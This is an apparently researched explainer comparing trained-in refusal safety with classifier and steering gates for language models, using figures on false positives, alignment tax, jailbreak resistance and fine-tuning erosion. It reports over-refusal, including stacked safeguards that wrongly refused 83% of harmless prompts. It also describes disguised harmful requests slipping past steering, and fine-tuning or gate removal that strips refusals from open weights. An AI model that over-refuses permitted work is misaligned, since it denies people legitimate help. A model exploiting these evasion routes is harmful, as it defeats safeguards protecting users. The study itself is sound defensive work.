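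The margin at first covered almost all of biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology requests triggered about 85% fewer switches. Users could ask the main model about symptoms and laboratory results again, but the classifier still redirects professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Most of the original loss therefore came from where Anthropic had set the boundary, which it could move by retraining only the classifier.

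An 85% reduction does not show how many harmless requests the classifier still flags, because the starting number is missing. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct flags and counts sessions rather than requests, so it does not give the false positive rate per request either. If each session had 20 requests, each with an independent 0.25% chance of being flagged, about 5% of sessions would include at least one flag.

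Other statements give no figures. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but that its safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5. According to its support page for the Fable models, Anthropic charges for some requests that a classifier blocks before any answer appears, including those in biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It says false positive rates are lowest in the categories it charges for, but does not give the rates. OpenAI expected its routing of GPT-5.3-Codex requests to affect "a very small portion of traffic". In its guidance on later cybersecurity models, OpenAI warns that the safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate research and temporarily limit a customer's access while the company reviews the activity.

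## Weight training and conditional intervention compared

Safety training can make a model slightly worse on every request, while a conditional intervention does so only on the few requests it misclassifies. A developer can measure both losses in points of accuracy on harmless requests.

### One measure of cost

Let $\ell(x)$ be the loss that safety training causes on a harmless request $x$. The cost of training is the average of this loss over all harmless traffic:

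$$C_{\text{train}} = \mathbb{E}[\ell(x)]$$

A gate lowers accuracy only when it acts by mistake, but it uses computing power and adds delay on every request. If $f$ is its false positive rate, $m$ the average loss per mistake and $k$ the cost of the computing and delay, then

$$C_{\text{gate}} = f\,m + k$$

This comparison leaves out $k$ for now. Suppose a model answers 80% of harmless questions correctly and safety training lowers that to 78.5%, a loss of 15 correct answers per 1,000 questions. A gate causes the same loss if it blocks 15 questions per 1,000 that the model would have answered correctly. It will also block some that the model would have got wrong anyway, so its false positive rate can be slightly higher, at $0.015 / 0.80 \approx 1.9\%$. In general, the two losses are equal when $f = C_{\text{train}}/m$. If the gate instead sends flagged questions to a fallback model with 70%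 accuracy, $m$ falls from 0.80 to 0.10, and the gate could wrongly flag 15% of harmless questions before it lost as many correct answers as the training.

Published losses from fine-tuning can be expressed as equivalent false positive rates. Full fine-tuning on refusals lowered Qwen's IFEval score from 64.33 to 57.30, and a gate that blocks requests would need a false positive rate of 10.9% to lower it as much. With gradient projection, the score was 63.03, which is equivalent to a rate of 2.0%. The classifiers that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic flagged 0.05% of queries, far below both rates, but they covered only one area of risk, while the refusal data covered many kinds of harm.

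The cost $k$ is harder to convert into points, because someone has to decide what a delay is worth. This cost also depends heavily on the design. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that writing out a chain of thought made a guard model about 100 times as expensive to run without measurably improving its accuracy. The model changed its first verdict on only about 5% of inputs. Steering takes far less computation. AlphaSteer multiplies the activation by a matrix at each steered layer. That matrix has the form $r w^{\top}$, so an engineer could replace the multiplication with one inner product and one vector addition. Full fine-tuning adds nothing to the cost of running the model.

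### What an average hides

If a share $\pi_s$ of harmless traffic concerns subject $s$, and the gate wrongly acts on a share $f_s$ of it, the overall false positive rate is

$$f = \sum_s \pi_s f_s$$

Suppose chemistry homework makes up 1.5% of traffic, and a gate wrongly blocks all of it and nothing else. The overall error rate is 1.5%, which looks like a smaller loss than the training caused in the earlier example, but it falls entirely on chemistry students, who get no help with their homework. A developer checking a random sample of 1,000 requests would see about 15 mistakes and might accept them. CAST's failure on mathematics was also concentrated in one subject.

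Fine-tuning also lowers scores unevenly across subjects, as Llama's results after refusal training showed. Those drops were partial, though, while a hard gate can eliminate performance on an entire subject. A fair comparison therefore needs the result for the worst subject as well as the average.

Safeguards can still block harmless prompts after careful calibration. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set the thresholds of several safeguards so that each blocked 1% of 805 general instructions, but the rate was different on other collections of harmless prompts.

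### Comparisons on the same model

Few experiments have compared the two approaches on the same model. In the most direct comparison, Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse malicious prompts, using as much data as they used for AlphaSteer. The jailbreak row shows the share of attacks that failed, averaged over seven attack methods.

| Test | Unmodified | Refusal training | AlphaSteer |
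|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks resisted | 49.4 | 68.6 | 92.7 |
| XSTest, harmless questions answered | 92.4 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaEval | 50.0 | 31.4 | 48.1 |
| MATH-500 | 45 | 27 | 46 |
| GSM8K | 81 | 79 | 84 |
| Time to prepare | – | 20 minutes | 90 seconds |

After refusal training, the model solved 18 fewer of 100 competition problems and scored nearly 19 points lower on AlpacaEval. AlphaSteer changed neither score by more than 2 points and stopped more attacks, so weaker safety doesn't explain its smaller loss. Refusal training brought resistance to three of the attack methods close to 100% but hardly changed it for two others.

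The result covers a single model and comes from the team that developed AlphaSteer. Better training might have narrowed the gap, since Lin, Wang and colleagues found that the learning rate alone can greatly affect how much general ability a model loses. AlphaSteer also used about 14,000 harmless prompts, and a fair comparison would train the rival method on a similar number of harmless prompts with good answers.

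The same team tested circuit breakers, which change the weights, on three models. The table shows the average of the four general scores.

| Model | Unmodified | Circuit breakers | CAST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.1 | 43.6 | 30.2 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.6 | 33.9 | 30.1 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 63.8 | 58.4 | 25.3 | 62.4 |

In every model, circuit breakers, which change the weights, preserved more ability than CAST but less than AlphaSteer. Since CAST and AlphaSteer are both conditional interventions, these results don't support a general ranking of weight training and conditional intervention.

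In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) extracted a steering vector from a small dataset, then fine-tuned models on the refusal examples in the same dataset. Steering every input and full fine-tuning gave similar trade-offs between safety and general ability, while rank-1 LoRA had little effect. If steering without a condition is no better than training, AlphaSteer's advantage probably comes from its condition.

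A weight change can contain a condition as well. *Steer2Edit* proposes a way to turn a steering vector $v$ into a permanent edit of selected parts of the model. For a part with weights $W$ and input $h$, the edit adds

$$\Delta W h = \lambda\,(k \cdot h)\,\hat v, \qquad k = \frac{W^{\top} v}{\lVert W^{\top} v\rVert}$$

where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. Since $k \cdot h$ is proportional to $v \cdot Wh$, the edit strengthens or weakens whatever the part already contributes along $v$, and does nothing when it contributes nothing. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this raised the share of attacks refused from 49.9% to 88.2%, while refusals on the hard harmless prompts of OR-Bench rose from 60.1% to 66.4%. Constant steering that produced nearly the same over-refusal, 65.8%, stopped only 60.5% of attacks.

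The edit still had a substantial alignment tax. Average general ability fell from 35.5% to 28.0% in that model and from 51.8% to 35.7% in the 70-billion-parameter version. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it fell by less than 1 point.

None of these experiments compares refusal training with an external classifier at the same level of safety, even though companies have published more data from real use on classifiers than on any other kind of gate.

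### Whether an intervention stays specific

An intervention can look precise on one set of prompts but not on another. Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that unrelated abilities, such as fluency and arithmetic, stay the same. Control specificity means that closely related behaviour that should not change stays the same. Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also stays the same when the inputs shift, such as when harmful requests are disguised.

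The table shows results for partial orthogonalisation, one of five methods tested for steering models to refuse fewer harmless prompts. The related behaviour is therefore the refusal of harmful prompts, which this method is designed to protect. It finds one direction for mistaken refusals and another for justified ones, makes the first perpendicular to the second, and removes the adjusted first direction from the activations. All figures are percentages.

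| Model | Hard harmless prompts answered | MMLU | Safe on harmful requests | Safe on disguised harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43 → 100 | 55 → 54 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52 → 87 | 62 → 60 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 → 92 | 49 → 51 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 35 → 55 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

Safety on disguised requests fell in all 20 combinations of the four models and five methods, by 5 to 30 points. Safety on plain harmful requests rose in 9 of the 20 and never fell by more than 10 points. A developer who looked only at the first three columns of results would have approved all four models.

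Steering for purposes other than refusal can also have side effects. When Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely more on a supplied text, the models still answered well when given no text, but irrelevant text misled them more often. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering for harmless purposes, such as producing JSON output, made every model tested refuse fewer harmful requests.

These methods steered every input, and Goyal and Daumé pushed the models away from refusal, so their study doesn't test gates directly, but their explanation also applies to gates. The activations of disguised harmful requests lay close to those of harmless ones, so a gate that reads them will tend to stay closed. The selective weight change that Jain and colleagues found had the same weakness. Both approaches depend on telling harmful inputs from harmless ones, explicitly in a gate and implicitly in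 trained weights, and both fail when a disguised request looks harmless.

How often they fail still depends on the method. Sheng and colleagues ran an automated attack with full access to the model and its steering. The unmodified Llama resisted 57.5% of attempts, compared with 79.5% under constant steering and 95.5% under AlphaSteer. A smooth condition therefore did not make the model easier to attack than constant steering did, at least within the 200 optimisation steps allowed.

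### Updates, removal and open weights

The approaches also differ in how easily they can be corrected, which scores don't measure. A company that runs its own model can replace an external classifier without changing the model, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its biology safeguards. To correct over-refusal in trained weights, the company has to retrain the model and repeat its tests of general ability.

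Because a gate is separate from the model's weights, it is easy to remove as well as to update. When a developer releases the weights openly, anyone who runs the model can leave out the classifier or the code that adds a steering vector. Safety trained into the weights is present in every copy, so it is the only one of these safeguards that protects people who run the model without adding anything.

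Steering is also awkward to deploy. Sun, Yan and colleagues point out that software for running models efficiently is usually designed for a fixed sequence of calculations, and that changing activations midway alters that sequence. Edited or fine-tuned weights need no special software.

Gates also differ in how well they keep working when the model changes. A classifier that uses only text works the same way after the model is fine-tuned, but a gate that uses the model's activations may not, because fine-tuning shifts them and the old threshold may no longer fit.

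### Why later fine-tuning weakens trained-in safety

Safety trained into a model's weights can be lost when later training changes those weights. *When Safety Routing Breaks* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 refusals, then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions with no harmful content. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered unsafely, along with their MMLU scores.

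| Later training | Llama, unsafe | Llama, MMLU | Qwen, unsafe | Qwen, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 63.1 | 0 | 73.7 |
| 100 examples, full fine-tuning | 59.6 | 47.2 | 67.5 | 68.7 |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 11.0 | 65.3 | 2.5 | 73.8 |
| 5,000 examples, full fine-tuning | 67.6 | 27.6 | 57.6 | 48.5 |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 31.2 | 63.2 | 16.7 | 70.5 |

The researchers conclude that safety is much more fragile than general ability. Qwen's results fit this well: after 100 examples, it had lost most of its safety but only 5 points on MMLU. But Llama lost 16 points, and after 5,000 examples it scored little better than guessing. Full fine-tuning in these runs was harsh enough to damage the model generally. The LoRA results are a better guide to careful fine-tuning. They show a smaller loss of safety, which grows with the amount of data.

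To explain the fragility, the researchers measured how sensitive the probability of refusal was to small changes in the weights. After 100 examples, this sensitivity had risen by a factor of 11.2 in one matrix of the final layer, compared with a factor of 1.2 for the sensitivity of science question answering. They argue that the model still detects harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal.

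In one test, they copied the safe model's final-layer activation into the fine-tuned model and recovered 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This test is weaker than it looks because hardly any computation follows the final layer, so copying its activation would restore the output almost regardless of where the damage lay. The ease of repair is better evidence. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% after the 100-example runs, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example runs. Just starting Llama's answers with an apology cut its unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1%.

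Springer and colleagues go further and argue that the curvature of the loss makes such damage inevitable, but their measurements are mixed. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, full fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 1.24 to 3.42, but Llama-3.2-3B's only from 1.11 to 1.38. With LoRA, the Llama model scored 1.10. The theory gives a lower bound on damage when certain conditions hold, and these results suggest that those conditions don't hold equally for every model and training method.

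They also tried to predict the damage from how far a weight change $\Delta\theta$ moves along directions to which safety is sensitive:

$$\text{overlap} = \Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's safe answers respond to each change in the weights. In practice, the team compressed both to a manageable size. For full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones but missed one damaging dataset. It did not work clearly for LoRA.

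A developer who wants to keep the refusals can restrict the later training. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, reverse the idea behind NSPO. They record the activations $X$ that harmful prompts produce and build a projection $P$ for which $PX$ is close to zero. A LoRA update of the form $BAP$ then changes almost nothing on those prompts, because $BAPX \approx 0$. After training Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics, they measured a harmful score of 3.6%, compared with 14.4% for the best earlier method. Accuracy was also slightly higher (28.0% instead of 26.0%).

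Developers can also repair safety after fine-tuning. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) presents a method that left false refusals almost unchanged in every model tested except one, where they rose by 1.3%. Restriction and repair both help a cooperative developer who weakens safety by accident, but neither stops someone who has the weights and wants to remove the refusals. Springer and colleagues doubt that safety training before release is enough for open-weight models, even when nobody intends harm, because they expect ordinary fine-tuning to erode it.

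### Using both

A company that hosts its own model can train it to refuse and also put a gate around it. If the gate misses a harmful request, the model may still refuse it, and the gate may catch one the model would have answered. The combination helps to the extent that the two fail on different inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that developers usually assume that they do, because the mechanisms look different, instead of measuring it.

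The objection is that the losses in accuracy add up. Safety training lowered the model's accuracy from 80% to 78.5%. Adding a gate that wrongly blocks 2% of questions would lower it further, to $0.785 \times 0.98 \approx 76.9\%$. The total loss would be 3.1 points, almost exactly the sum of the 1.5 points from training and the 1.6 points from using the gate alone.

Mistaken refusals combine in a similar way. If two safeguards each refuse 2% of harmless prompts and neither affects the other, together they will refuse between 2% and 4%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. In practice, safeguards may affect each other. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards around a small open model and predicted from separate measurements that the system would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. Some of the safeguards change the prompt that later ones receive, which could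 explain the gap. Few products would use such a strict combination, but the result shows that testing safeguards separately can understate their combined rate of mistaken refusals.

The increase can also be small. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes a research agent with checks at several stages. With a check on the user's input alone, the agent blocked 45.1% of harmful cases and refused 6.4% of harmless ones. Adding checks on its plan and its research raised these figures to 50.1% and 6.8%. Changing the model that performed the checks made a larger difference. GPT-5 blocked 62.5% of harmful cases and wrongly refused 5.9% of harmless ones, while GPT-4o blocked 53.6% and wrongly refused 3.7%.

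A developer who uses a gate could also train the model more gently. In the refusal experiment by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, averaging the old and new weights cut Llama's alignment tax from 2.3 points to 0.6 but lowered its StrongReject score from 97 to 77. If a gate could restore the lost resistance while adding less than 1.7 points of tax, users with harmless requests would be better off than with full training alone. The team did not test the averaged model with a gate, so whether a gate could do this is unknown.
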